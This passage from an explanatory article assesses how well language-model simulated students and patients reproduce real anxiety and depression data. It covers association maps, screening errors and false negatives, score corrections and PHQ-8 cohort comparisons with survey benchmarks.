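The simulated students hardly differed from one another. The standard deviation of the degree of "anxiety" was 1.91 and 2.89 in the two human samples, but 0.59 for GPT-3.5 and 0.54 for GPT-4o. Low spread by itself reduces explained variance. If everyone in a room is nearly the same height, height will predict almost nothing about their weight, even though taller people are still heavier.

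The size of the relation is a better thing to compare. It follows from the published figures:

points of maths anxiety per extra link = correlation × spread of scores / spread of links.

| | Correlation between degree of "anxiety" and total score | Points of maths anxiety per extra link |
|---|---|---|
| First student sample | 0.42 | 2.9 |
| Second student sample | 0.58 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 2.1 |

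GPT-4o's correlation looks negligible next to the human ones, but an extra link goes with about two points of maths anxiety in the simulation and about three among people. If the 70 real students had varied as little in their links as GPT-4o's did, and nothing else about them had changed, their correlation of 0.42 would have dropped to 0.13 as well. By the slope test in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, this particular relation even carries over to GPT-4o. Its slope is just distinguishable from zero, and its distance from the human slopes is within sampling error. (That error is large, so the true slope could also be close to zero.)

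GPT-4o's simulated students are still not good stand-ins for real ones. If almost all of them have five or six links to "anxiety", there are hardly any maps from very anxious students to study, which is a serious fault in research on distress. The team's description of the problem fits GPT-3.5, but GPT-4o's fault is variance compression, which calls for a different remedy.

One simple explanation for the lack of variety is that the persona prompt gave four background facts but nothing about anxiety, past marks or bad experiences with a teacher. Ciringione and colleagues write that the models' associations failed to predict "their own prompted 'anxiety' levels", but the prompt didn't set an anxiety level. If the model answered the questionnaire and the word task in separate calls, only those four facts could have made the same simulated student anxious in both.

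This weakens the simulation as a control, because real students have different histories and the simulated students had none. The relation could therefore be missing because the machine lacks emotion, as the team argues, or because the prompt lacked information. A fairer test would give the model each real student's history without that student's map, then check whether the model could reproduce the map. Prompts with only demographics also did poorly in Park and colleagues' tests, but most studies use them, so the result is still a valid warning about those studies.

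The human samples also have gaps. The team recruited unpaid volunteers from one department through social media and word of mouth. For the second sample, it recruited 80 students and analysed 57, excluding those who gave no associations for "math" and "anxiety" and those with more than a third of their answers missing. The team describes avoidance as a typical response to maths anxiety, so the 23 excluded students may have included some of the most anxious, and the human data may therefore omit some distress too.

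### Symptoms in place of situations

The team also merged the maps of students above and below the median maths anxiety score. They did this for the first human sample and both models, which had all answered the same 40 cues.

The clearest omission was a dislike of maths. Human students saw "math" as negative whether their anxiety was high or low. Both groups of GPT-3.5 students saw it as positive, and so did GPT-4o's low-anxiety group. These simulated students also came up with "number theory" and "differential geometry", which none of the psychology students mentioned. A researcher who relied on them would wrongly conclude that students with low anxiety scores like maths.

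Every group saw "anxiety" as negative but associated it with different things. The anxious human students linked it to exams, tests, fear, panic and embarrassment. GPT-3.5 mostly listed symptoms, such as "tension" and "nervousness". GPT-4o again came closer to people, with "test" and "exams" among its associations and, in the high-anxiety group, "mathematics". The 33 anxious human students linked 81 different words to "anxiety", while 142 simulated students from GPT-3.5 produced 36 and 149 from GPT-4o produced 32. The cues were identical and the simulated groups were much larger, so the simulated students' vocabulary really was narrower. In the 2023 study, however, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave more associations for "math" than the students did, so the range of a language model's associations depends on the model and on how researchers question it.

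### Exams on one side, anxiety on the other

The best evidence for detached distress comes from *Complex networks map test anxiety and wellbeing levels in students and ChatGPT* (Franchino, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, also at Trento, used the same persona prompt as before to simulate high-school, physics and psychology students with GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download.

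The simulated students' responses to exams were at least as negative as those of the real students. Real psychology students with low maths anxiety still linked "exam" to some positive words, such as "effort", "determination" and "satisfaction". Their simulated counterparts gave fewer and blander positive words, such as "questions" and "learning". The simulated students' responses also treated "anxiety" as negative.

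The Jaccard overlap between "exam" and "anxiety" was above 0.13 in the human groups with high maths anxiety, but rarely above 0.04 in the simulated groups. Franchino and colleagues conclude that anxiety is part of how students think about exams, while in the model's output the two are related but separate subjects.

The maps behind these figures differ enormously in size:

| High-anxiety group | Words linked to "exam" | Words linked to "anxiety" | Words in the whole map |
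|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 155 | 252 | 3,475 |
| Simulated psychology students | 37 | 32 | 1,025 |
| High-school students | 48 | 74 | 1,207 |
| Simulated high-school students | 14 | 13 | 520 |

An overlap of 0.13 for the human psychology students means about 47 shared words, while 0.04 for their simulated counterparts means two or three. In the simulated high-school group, a single shared word gives 0.04 and a second would double it, so one association can decide the result. Larger maps also produce more overlap by chance. If the neighbours of "exam" and "anxiety" were random words from each map, the overlap would be about 0.03 for the human psychology students and 0.02 for the simulated ones. Chance therefore gives the humans a higher overlap, but the difference is much smaller than the three- or fourfold gap that the team found.

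A bigger problem is that the groups did not all answer the same cues. The simulated students all answered one set of 40, the high-school students from northern Italy answered another, and the psychology students, whom the team tested over several years, answered four different sets between them. These differences, which appear in Franchino and colleagues' own list of materials, contradict their argument that the choice of cues can't explain the gap because the simulated students saw "the same academic cue set".

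The cues given to the high-school students included "stress", "fear", "panic", "failure" and "grade", none of which appears among the cues listed for the simulated students. A student who reads "stress" and writes "exam" and "anxiety" makes "stress" a shared neighbour of both words. The simulated students had fewer chances to link words in this way.

The cues may also have contributed to the clinical language. Franchino and colleagues report that people linked "anxiety" to school, exams and grades, while the model tended to link it to "panic", "stress" and "psychopathology". For "wellbeing", people named sleep, diet and exercise, and the model named therapy and mental illness. The simulated students' cues appear to be the 40 from the 2025 study, which included "psychopathology" and "psychotherapist". If a model answers "anxiety" to the cue "psychopathology", the clinical word enters the map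 around "anxiety" because the researchers chose it as a cue.

The contrast isn't complete either. For the simulated psychology students with low maths anxiety, "exam" and "tests" were among the best-connected words around "anxiety". These students did link anxiety directly to exams, but this is the one kind of link that doesn't raise the overlap score.

Map size also affects the emotional comparison. The team counted the words in each map that people commonly associate with each of eight emotions and checked whether there were more than in random word lists of the same length. Fear words were unusually common around "anxiety" for both human and simulated psychology students, but sadness words were unusually common only for the humans. The team infers that people associate anxiety with a broader range of feelings than the model does. However, for a given share of sad words, the test score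 grows with the square root of the number of words in the map. Even with the same share of sad words as the anxious human group, the simulated group would have scored about 1.5, below the 1.96 the team required. The model may have left out sadness, or its map may have been too small for the test to detect it.

The data are public, so other researchers could repeat the comparison using only the psychology students who saw the same cues as the simulated students, with maps of equal size. Until someone does, the size of the gap in overlap is uncertain, although its direction is plausible.

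### Mathematics and teachers

*Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* covers school subjects and teachers. It uses the same data as the exam study, so the two papers don't confirm each other independently. Its discussion section refers to nearly a thousand human observations, but only 606 of the 994 came from people, and the other 388 came from GPT-OSS.

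This paper contains the strongest evidence that overlap tracks anxiety in people. The overlap between "mathematics" and "anxiety" was 0.13 for psychology students with high maths anxiety, but only 0.02 to 0.04 for people with low maths anxiety. The high- and low-anxiety psychology students had maps of nearly the same size and came from the same cohorts, so neither size nor cues can easily explain the difference. In the simulated groups the overlap stayed below 0.02, so by this measure even the simulated students with high anxiety scores resembled people with little maths anxiety.

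Human psychology students saw both "teacher" and "professor" as negative, while simulated psychology students saw "teacher" as positive and "professor" as neutral. The human students did mention support, help and respect, but their negative associations clustered around evaluation, the blackboard and mathematics. A university that used the simulated students to find out whether its teaching staff contribute to students' anxiety would get a reassuring answer that its real students would not have given.

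The simulated students were sometimes more positive than the real ones and sometimes more negative, so a researcher couldn't correct the errors by assuming that the simulation is always too positive. They were more negative about statistics. In the high-anxiety high-school group, they were positive about physics while the real students were negative, but in the physics students' group, they were only neutral while the real students were positive. The simulation still reproduced the broad pattern of students admiring science and disliking the maths and statistics behind it. GPT-OSS had evidently picked up common attitudes to school subjects, but it was less accurate about which students hold them and what they blame.

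### Stress as a number in a simulated classroom

Some researchers also track the stress of simulated students over time. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (September 2026) described a virtual class of 20 students who can take their worries to a chatbot. They studied what happens to the whole class when the chatbot always agrees, only listens, offers solutions, or blames the student.

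Each of these students is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, including one for stress, whereas simulated respondents are usually played by a language model. Every morning at school adds 0.02 to the student's stress, a quarrel adds 0.12 and confiding in a friend takes off 0.12. When stress is high enough, the student may confide in a friend, keep quiet or send the chatbot one of three prewritten messages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the reply. A second call to the same model determines from the exchange how much the student's stress, happiness and other values change.

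The results depend on the size of those changes, which nobody has checked against real students. With the sizes the model gave, average stress after 50 days was 0.12 lower with the always-agreeing chatbot than with no chatbot, across ten classes. When Tamai and Dan reran one class with every change cut to 30% of its size, stress was higher with the agreeing chatbot (0.53) than without it (0.49). A chat with it lowered a student's stress by only about 0.04, and often replaced a talk with a friend that would have lowered it by 0.12.

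The evaluating model's input also included a label on each message, such as "dependence". When the researchers replaced the labels with neutral ones in one run, average happiness under the agreeing chatbot ended at 0.67, compared with 0.38 to 0.49 in seven runs with the original labels. No student stopped attending in that run, compared with five to eight in the runs with the original labels.

The effects on self-reliance and dependence on the chatbot were more consistent. The agreeing chatbot lowered self-reliance and raised dependence in all ten classes, and both effects kept their direction when the researchers cut the changes to 30%. Tamai and Dan say that their numbers "do not measure effects on human users" and present the results as hypotheses to test.

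A careless reader could easily mistake the stress curve for a forecast about real pupils, and the rules can hide distress even within the simulation. A student whose happiness reaches zero stops attending permanently, but their last stress value stays in the class average. Keeping a worry to oneself raises self-reliance by 0.03, while confiding in a friend who isn't part of a quarrel raises it by only 0.02, so students who tell nobody what is wrong appear to be coping better on that measure.

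## False negatives and what counts as one

Ciringione and colleagues warned that screening students with digital twins could yield false negatives, a term with a narrow meaning in medical testing. A false negative is a person who has a condition that the test misses, and a false positive is a person without the condition whom the test flags. To count either, a researcher needs each person's test result and their true state, usually determined by a more thorough assessment such as a clinical interview.

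In this invented example, a university screens 1,000 students, of whom 100 are seriously distressed:

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the condition, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of distressed students whom the test flags, here 80%, so the test misses 20% of them. Specificity is the share of the other students whom the test does not flag, here 810 out of 900, or 90%.

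The base rate of distress affects how often a flag is correct. Of the 170 flagged students, 80 are distressed, which is 47%. If only 20 of the 1,000 students were distressed, the same test would flag 16 of them and 98 students who were not distressed, so only 14% of the flagged students would be distressed.

A low base rate also makes a model's accuracy look more impressive than it is. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, had five language models read interviews with 555 adults and judge whether each person had a disorder, then compared the judgments with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. The best model was right about depression 86% of the time, but only 81 of the 555 people had depression, so a program that flagged nobody would have been right 85% of the time. For anxiety disorders, the best model was right 72% of the time, and flagging nobody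 would have been right 73% of the time. The models did better than chance (they scored between 0.16 and 0.38 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but a clinic couldn't tell from their accuracy how many people they would miss.

### Undercounts and null results

A simulated group can contain too few distressed members. This error is an undercount, not a false negative, because the simulated members don't stand for particular real people. If a simulation of 1,000 students has 40 distressed members and a real student body of the same size has 100, the simulation has 60 too few, but nobody can identify 60 particular students it missed.

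A correct count can also hide false negatives. Suppose a test flags 100 of the 1,000 students above, but only 50 of them are distressed. The university would have the right number for its annual report but would have missed half of the students who needed help. A researcher can correct an undercount by adjusting the total, but that doesn't identify the students the test missed.

In an experiment, simulated respondents may show no effect of something that would have affected people. Statisticians also call this a false negative, but the study misses an effect rather than a person. Cui and colleagues' simulations missed some published effects. If a breathing exercise calms real students but has no effect in the simulation, a school that trusts the simulation will drop a useful exercise.

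### How one data set can overcount and undercount

The maths anxiety scores that Ciringione and colleagues published show how easily an overcount can turn into an undercount. Suppose we call a student highly anxious if he or she scores more than one standard deviation above the human average. The average was 48.84 and the standard deviation 13.19, so the cut-off is 62.03. To estimate how many simulated students pass it, we calculate how far the cut-off lies from their own average:

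z = (cut-off − average) / standard deviation.

For GPT-3.5, z is (62.03 − 74.35) / 5.49, or about −2.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, 99% of them lie above that point.

A researcher might notice that the simulated students are too anxious on average and subtract the difference from every score, taking 25.51 points off each GPT-3.5 score and 13.32 off each GPT-4o score. The last column shows the result.

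| | Average | Standard deviation | Share above 62.03 | Share above 62.03 after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students | 48.84 | 13.19 | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.35 | 5.49 | 99% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.16 | 8.90 | 51% | 7% |

In a group of 1,000, GPT-3.5 would produce 988 highly anxious students before the correction and 8 after it, compared with about 159 among people. The correction fixes the average but leaves the simulated scores too close together, so hardly any reach the cut-off. The researcher could also stretch the scores to match the human spread, but that requires a human sample, which already provides the share of highly anxious students.

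The cut-off is only an illustration, and a score of 63 doesn't mean that a student needs help. The 16% is approximate because the human scores are skewed, with a longer tail at the anxious end. It also depends on the sample, and about a quarter of the study's second group of psychology students scored 64 or more. The overcount doesn't depend on assuming a bell curve, since about three-quarters of the GPT-3.5 students scored at least 71.

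Suppose a university screened for anxiety by simulating each student from the four background facts in the persona prompt, and suppose those facts are unrelated to anxiety. The simulation would flag anxious and calm students at the same rate, so its sensitivity would equal the share of students it flags. The same figures suggest that, with GPT-3.5's original scores, it would miss about 1% of the anxious students and wrongly flag 99% of the calm ones. With the corrected scores, it would miss about 99% of the anxious students.

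The team's warning about false negatives, which was an inference, therefore holds only for some uses of the simulation. If a university had used the uncorrected scores, false positives would have been the bigger problem.

### Measuring a miss rate

A study could measure how many people digital twins miss in the following way:

1. Clinicians interview a sample of real students and decide which of them are distressed, without seeing any simulated answers.
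2. Researchers build a twin of each student from other data, leaving out the screening questionnaire and anything that reveals the clinicians' decision.
3. They fix the cut-off in advance.
4. Each twin answers the questionnaire.
5. The researchers count the distressed students whose twins score below the cut-off.

To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points, the researchers would need about 60 distressed students, which means recruiting about 600 if one student in ten is distressed. They should also compare the twins with the students' own questionnaire answers, because a university that can collect enough data for a good twin can usually ask the student directly.

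Clinical interviews matter because questionnaires miss people too. *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* (2026) compares a self-report depression scale with clinicians' ratings using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher than a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scale's AUC was 0.79 overall but only 0.35 among people with alexithymia, who have difficulty identifying and describing their feelings. Researchers who treated the scale as the truth would record some depressed people with alexithymia as healthy and never count them as missed.

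No study seems to have measured the miss rate of digital twins in this way. Toubia and colleagues could approximate it with their existing data by withholding people's answers on depression and anxiety from the twins and having the twins predict them. However, this would compare the predictions with self-reports, not with a clinician's judgment.

The closest available figures come from De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*. The team, also at Trento, had the open model Mistral Small complete depression questionnaires as thousands of personas and explain each answer. They then trained a simpler program to estimate the depression score from the emotions in the explanations and the way their words were connected. They applied this program, without retraining it, to transcribed speech from 63 patients with diagnosed depression and 52 people without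 it.

The program trained on the PHQ-9, which adds a question about suicidal thoughts to the PHQ-8, missed 38% of the patients. A version trained on another questionnaire, the DASS-21, missed 27%. Both wrongly flagged 38% of the people without depression. (The DASS-21 version's scores run above the range that the paper gives for its scale, so its result is less certain.)

It is interesting that a program trained only on simulated text can detect depression in real speech at all, but the researchers used the human diagnoses to choose the cut-off. The PHQ-9 version gave the typical patient a score of 6.4, so at the usual cut-off of 10 it would have missed more than half of the patients. None of the 115 speakers had a digital twin. The personas supplied the training text, and the program scored the speakers from their own words.

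### Scoring a person's own words

Using a model to score what someone has said or written is different from using it to answer as that person. When scoring, the model has the person's own words to go on besides age and gender, and researchers can check each score against the person's true state. Good scoring results therefore don't show that simulated respondents are accurate.

Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Objective quantification of mood states using large language models*, asked 422 people several open questions about topics such as mood, sleep and energy, each requiring an answer of at least 30 words. The researchers gave each answer to a small language model, had it complete the matching multiple-choice question 50 times, and averaged the results. The correlation between these averages and people's own multiple-choice answers ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across questions. The model could also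 estimate total scores on other depression and anxiety questionnaires from the same texts.

This is good evidence that short texts contain a lot of information about mood, but a correlation doesn't show how many people the model missed. The model tended to score people too high, especially those who reported no symptom. Onysk and Huys suggest that people rarely write that they are free of a problem, so their texts contain little evidence that it is absent. Scoring people too high would mostly cause false positives, but on one depression questionnaire the model scored the most depressed people too low, which could cause false negatives.

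Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, measured both errors directly. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to create 880 "raters", and applied them to 189 interviews. The people interviewed had also completed the PHQ-8, and about 30% of them had scored 10 or more. Two of the models ranked people almost equally well but made very different decisions. For every 100 people, their typical results were:

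| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Cases found, out of 30 | 16 | 29 |
| Cases missed | 14 | 1 |
| False positives | 8 | 51 |

The difference comes from how high each model scores people on average. Small changes to the set-up can have a similar effect. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points. Across the middle half of the 880 raters, sensitivity ranged from 47% to 100%. A sensitivity figure therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt, answer format and cut-off, and a clinic that changes any of these needs to measure it again. Lin tested fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so the leading models may be more consistent.

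Reviews have found reasonable average detection rates. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 studies and found a sensitivity of 76%, which means missing about one depressed person in four. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) estimated 83% for GPT-4 in detecting depression, anxiety, trauma and suicide risk, but the studies varied so much that the likely result of a new one ranged from 2% to 100%. A clinic would need to test the model on its own patients before relying on such an average. More than half of the 66 studies in the review used written case descriptions or simulations, and only seven collected new data from live use.

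Zhu and colleagues studied why GPT-4.1 Mini misses people with a disorder by counting symptom words in the reasons it gave for its decisions. For people with post-traumatic stress disorder, the reasons contained more symptom words when the model missed the disorder (6.3 on average) than when it detected it (4.7). The same was true of anxiety, where the reasons for missed cases also contained more references to coping and support. The researchers conclude that the model often identified symptoms but gave them less weight when the person seemed to be managing.

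This pattern would be worrying, because many distressed people still go to work and see their friends. But a keyword count can include symptoms mentioned only to rule them out. The sample negative answer that Zhu and colleagues print lists low mood, loss of pleasure and hopelessness as things the person did not report. The interviewers asked about stressful experiences, not directly about symptoms, so some people may never have mentioned the symptoms that led to their diagnosis.

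### What each error costs

A school or clinic can't choose a sensible cut-off without deciding how bad each error is. If a student has a probability p of being distressed, flagging the student is worthwhile when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false positive.

If a miss is nine times as costly as a false positive, the school should flag anyone whose probability is above 10%.

In Lin's comparison, Mistral finds 13 more cases than Qwen but adds 43 false positives. It is the better choice if missing a case does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false positive (43 divided by 13). That seems likely in a school where a flag leads to a short, private talk with a counsellor. The talk takes some time and may embarrass a student who is fine, but a distressed student whom nobody notices may struggle for the rest of the year. A false positive does more harm if the flag goes on the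 student's record or alarms the parents, and Qwen may then be the better choice.

A clinic with only 24 appointments would see about 9 real cases if it picked people at random from the 80 whom Mistral flags, compared with 16 if it saw everyone whom Qwen flags. The false positives would take appointments from people who need them. The clinic could avoid most of this loss by seeing Mistral's highest scorers first, since the two models rank people about equally well.

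An undercount mostly affects planning. A university that relied on the corrected GPT-3.5 scores would prepare for 8 highly anxious students in every 1,000 instead of about 159. Its counsellors would be overwhelmed, but the university would have no list of missed students to reveal the mistake.

Correcting a model's scores still leaves a choice between errors. Lin used the questionnaire answers of 40 people to adjust the raters' scores in several ways, then tested each method on everyone else. A standard linear correction made the raters more accurate overall, but half of them then detected no more than 42% of the cases, because the correction pulls scores towards the average and fewer people reach the cut-off. When Lin chose each cut-off to catch at least 80% of the cases among the 40, the raters detected 78% of the cases among the others, but they differed more often in whom they flagged.

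## Simulated patients and depression scores

The people in Lin's interviews described their own symptoms, but a model simulating a patient has to invent them, usually from a few facts about a person or a stated diagnosis. Trainee counsellors practise on simulated patients, and developers use them to test chatbots before real patients use the chatbots. Some researchers generate cohorts of simulated patients because real mental health records are private and hard to obtain. A believable conversation may be enough for a first practice session, but a cohort also needs the right number of people at each level of depression, and a chatbot test needs simulated users who make the same mistakes as real users.

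Much of the evidence on cohorts uses the PHQ-8. Its eight symptoms are loss of interest, low mood, poor sleep, lack of energy, changes in appetite, low self-worth, trouble concentrating, and moving unusually slowly or restlessly. Totals of 0 to 4 indicate little or no depression, 5 to 9 mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe and 20 to 24 severe depression. These bands come from the nine-item PHQ-9, whose scoring guidance sets 10 as the threshold between watchful waiting and active treatment.

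### Coherent patients, wrong population

For *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) fill in the PHQ-8 for 120 American demographic profiles, one for each combination of five racial categories, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each model answered 30 times per profile under each of two framings, giving 28,800 sets of answers. In one framing, the prompt listed the facts as a clinician would enter them in a form, and in the other it presented them as a first-person introduction. Both prompts included an instruction to base the answers on how likely the symptoms were for that group in the US population.

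Individually, the simulated patients mostly made sense. A diagnosis of major depression requires low mood or loss of interest, so Keough checked whether every patient with a total of 10 or more had scored at least 2 on one of those two items. Of 9,590 such patients, 257 (2.68%) had not. To estimate the failure rate expected by chance, Keough kept each patient's total and redrew the eight answers at the rates the same model had used for that group. That rate was 10.4%. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest failure rate, at 0.35%, while GLM-4.7 failed 6.24% of the time, no better than its own chance rate. No clinician reviewed the cases, so the result shows only that most of them satisfy one arithmetic rule.

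Keough then compared the totals with those of real adults in the 2005 to 2018 data from NHANES, a national health survey. The main comparison leaves out transgender personas, who made up half of the simulated patients. Transgender people are under one percent of adults, and the survey doesn't identify them.

| PHQ-8 total | US adults | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 77.1% | 26.5% |
| 5–9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
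| 10–19 | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| 20–24 | 0.6% | 0% |

The simulated averages were too high for every group with a benchmark, by 2.8 points for people on high incomes and 5.5 for people on low incomes. The low-income personas were also on Medicaid, the public health insurance for poorer Americans, and real adults on Medicaid report more depression than others with similar incomes. Compared with low-income adults on Medicaid, these personas scored 4.2 points too high. The treatment threshold of 10 was reached by 18.2% of simulated patients and 7.5% of survey respondents, and the simulated share ranged from 9.4% to 23.6% across models. The clinician's framing raised scores by only 0.3 points.

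The apparent size of the excess depends on the comparison group. The average score of American adults rose from 3.0 in the years Keough used to 4.0 in 2021–2023, partly because people in the later survey answered privately on a computer. Against the newer figures, the smallest excess falls from 2.8 to 1.8 points. The prompt also described a "Standardized Patient", and people who see a doctor are more depressed than average. Keough estimates that primary care patients average between 4.6 and 5.6, compared with 7.0 in the simulation. One American online panel averaged 6.4, although such panels tend to attract people with more depressive symptoms. The simulated scores are probably too high for any ordinary group of patients, but the excess may be closer to two points than to four or five.

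### Too much distress and no severe cases

None of the 14,400 simulated patients in the main comparison scored 20 or more. At the rate in the survey, about 85 of them should have. (Among all 28,800, sixteen did, and every one was a transgender persona.)

A group can have too high an average and still lack severe cases, because most of the people who determine the average have low or middling scores. Suppose ten real people score 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 22, and ten simulated people score 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 11. The simulated average is 7.4, about twice the real average of 3.6, but no simulated person scores close to the 22 of the one real person who urgently needs help. DeepSeek-V3's simulated patients showed a similar pattern, with an average near 8 and a standard deviation of 1.65, so a score of 20 would have been about seven standard deviations above their average. As with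 the maths anxiety scores, subtracting the excess from everyone's score would only move the simulated patients further from the severe band.

The models produced this pattern because they chose both ends of the answer scale less often than real adults. Real adults answered "not at all" to 75% of the questions and "nearly every day" to 4%, while the models gave those answers 34% and 1% of the time. A program trained to detect depression on such a cohort would have no severe cases in its training data. If the cohort came from DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini, the data would also include very few healthy people, because fewer than 5% of those models' simulated patients scored below 5.

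Keough's design can't show whether simulated patients vary as much as real people do. The prompt gave only a race, gender, income and relationship status, with no personal history that might make one patient's mood differ from another's, and the 30 runs repeated the same prompt. This design may explain some of the missing severe cases, because severe depression is unlikely in every demographic group and the model was told to give likely answers. But it can't explain why the other simulated patients scored so high. The most common total in the simulation was 8, compared with 0 among American adults.

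The same limit affects another of Keough's results. Two runs of an identical prompt put the patient in different severity bands 35% of the time with the clinician's framing and 32% with the first-person one. More than half of these changes crossed the treatment threshold. This is a serious fault if someone uses a single run as a particular patient's score, since about one patient in five would fall on the other side of the threshold in a second run. It is less clearly a fault in a simulated population, where each run represents a different person. Based on the survey, two American adults picked at random would fall in different bands about 38% of the time.

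In a follow-up with 12 of the 120 groups, making the models always choose the most likely next token, instead of drawing at random, cut the changes in scores from 32% to 13%. GPT-4o-mini then gave the same total in all 30 runs for more than half of the groups, but GLM-4.7 hardly changed. In 15 of 48 combinations of model and group, the patient had scored 10 or more in some of the ordinary runs and less than 10 in others. Under the new setting, the scores usually fell on only one side of 10, with no sign that the case was borderline.

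Some differences between groups also disappeared in the simulation. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults, and Hispanic adults 0.24 points higher. In the simulation, both groups scored slightly lower than White personas, by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. The survey gaps are small on a 24-point scale, but a researcher who used the simulated cohort to study health inequality would wrongly conclude that they didn't exist. The gap between low and high incomes grew from 2.0 points in the survey to 4.8 in the simulation, although the survey gap is 3.3 if the low-income adults are also on Medicaid. Correcting for each characteristic separately wouldn't fully fix these errors, because Keough found that such corrections miss combinations of characteristics by about 0.4 points.

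Keough used the PHQ-8 instead of the PHQ-9 because the ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm, might have led the models to refuse. The study therefore has no evidence on how well the models simulate these thoughts, the symptom a clinic would least want a simulation to get wrong.

The average level of distress a model simulates also depends on how the researcher presents the questions. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) had four older OpenAI models answer the PHQ-9 as a random member of the public, 100 times with each question in a separate call and 100 times with all nine together. GPT-4o mini averaged 17.5 (moderately severe depression) with separate questions and 5.6 (mild depression) with the full questionnaire. The other three models also scored lower on the full questionnaire, by 2.4 to 6.2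 points. O'Malley suggests that a model recognises the questionnaire and gives more socially acceptable answers, as people sometimes do, but notes that the longer prompt could have lowered the scores in other ways.

### Why the factor structure can still look right

Other researchers used a different test and reached a more favourable conclusion. Keough cites a 2026 study by Villarreal-Zegarra and Bellido-Boza, who generated synthetic answers to the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire. They reported that the answers had a good factor structure and high internal consistency. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) makes a matching factor structure a condition for using simulated answers to develop new questionnaires.

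Factor analysis tests whether the items behave as if they all depended on one or a few underlying quantities. For a depression questionnaire with one factor, the score on item k is

xₖ = μₖ + λₖF + eₖ.

F is how depressed the person is, λₖ (the loading) is how strongly the item depends on it, μₖ is the item's average score and eₖ is everything else that affects the item. The correlation between two items depends on the loadings and on e, but not on μₖ. If a language model adds half a point to each of the eight items for every patient, the PHQ-8 total rises by four points and the fit of the factor model stays the same. A study of factor structure can therefore give a good result for a cohort whose average score is far too high.

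Internal consistency can even reward a fault. Its usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items k and their average correlation r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For an eight-item scale, Cronbach's α is 0.84 if the average correlation between items is 0.4 and 0.95 if it is 0.7. Scores from simulated patients whose symptoms correlate too strongly would therefore seem more reliable than scores from real patients.

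Researchers could also honestly reach different conclusions about the structure of simulated answers depending on which language model they chose. Keough fitted a one-factor model to the survey and to twelve simulated groups, and measured fit by the average mismatch between the observed correlations and those the factor model implies. A mismatch below 0.08 counted as a good fit. The survey's was 0.04, but none of the simulated groups passed when Keough pooled the four language models. Taken separately, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 each passed in nine of the twelve groups, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini passed in none. With a method better suited to four-option answers, the counts for Gemini and GLM fell to six and four.

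Questionnaire items can group correctly in simulated answers without each item working as it does in people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, personality items in simulated answers often grouped into the expected five traits, but more than half of the loadings differed from the human ones. *The Average Patient* cites a similar finding by Shen and Han, who tested four open models and found that the items of the PHQ-9 (depression) and GAD-7 (anxiety) did not function as they do in survey respondents.

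Items can also correlate for reasons unrelated to depression. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models without assigning them a persona. A single dimension accounted for 47% of the differences between the models' questionnaire scores. It partly reflected how readily a model agrees with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers are. Simulated patients answer under a persona, so the result may not apply to them. But it shows that a questionnaire validated on people can produce orderly scores from models while measuring something else.

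### Naming the severity

Keough's prompts left the model to decide how depressed each person was. *The Average Patient* tests the alternative of stating the severity in the prompt, with 17 models and the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27. Severe cases are then easy to get, but most patients with a milder label come out too ill:

| Severity in the prompt | PHQ-9 band | Median simulated total |
|---|---|---|
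| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

The paper's explanation is that a model turns the label into one typical answer and gives it to nearly every item. An answer of 1 throughout makes 9, an answer of 2 makes 18 and an answer of 3 makes 27. The medians for moderate and severe depression come close to this, although the one for mild depression is higher. (A model may also read "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a total of at least 10.)

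A more serious problem is that simulated patients are too alike in their symptoms, even when their totals are right. Of two real patients with a total of 16, one may sleep badly and take no interest in anything, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. Among people with totals from 15 to 24, only about half to three-fifths reported all eight symptoms on the PHQ-8, compared with at least 99% of simulated patients with the same totals. Across eight questionnaires, real respondents differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients did.

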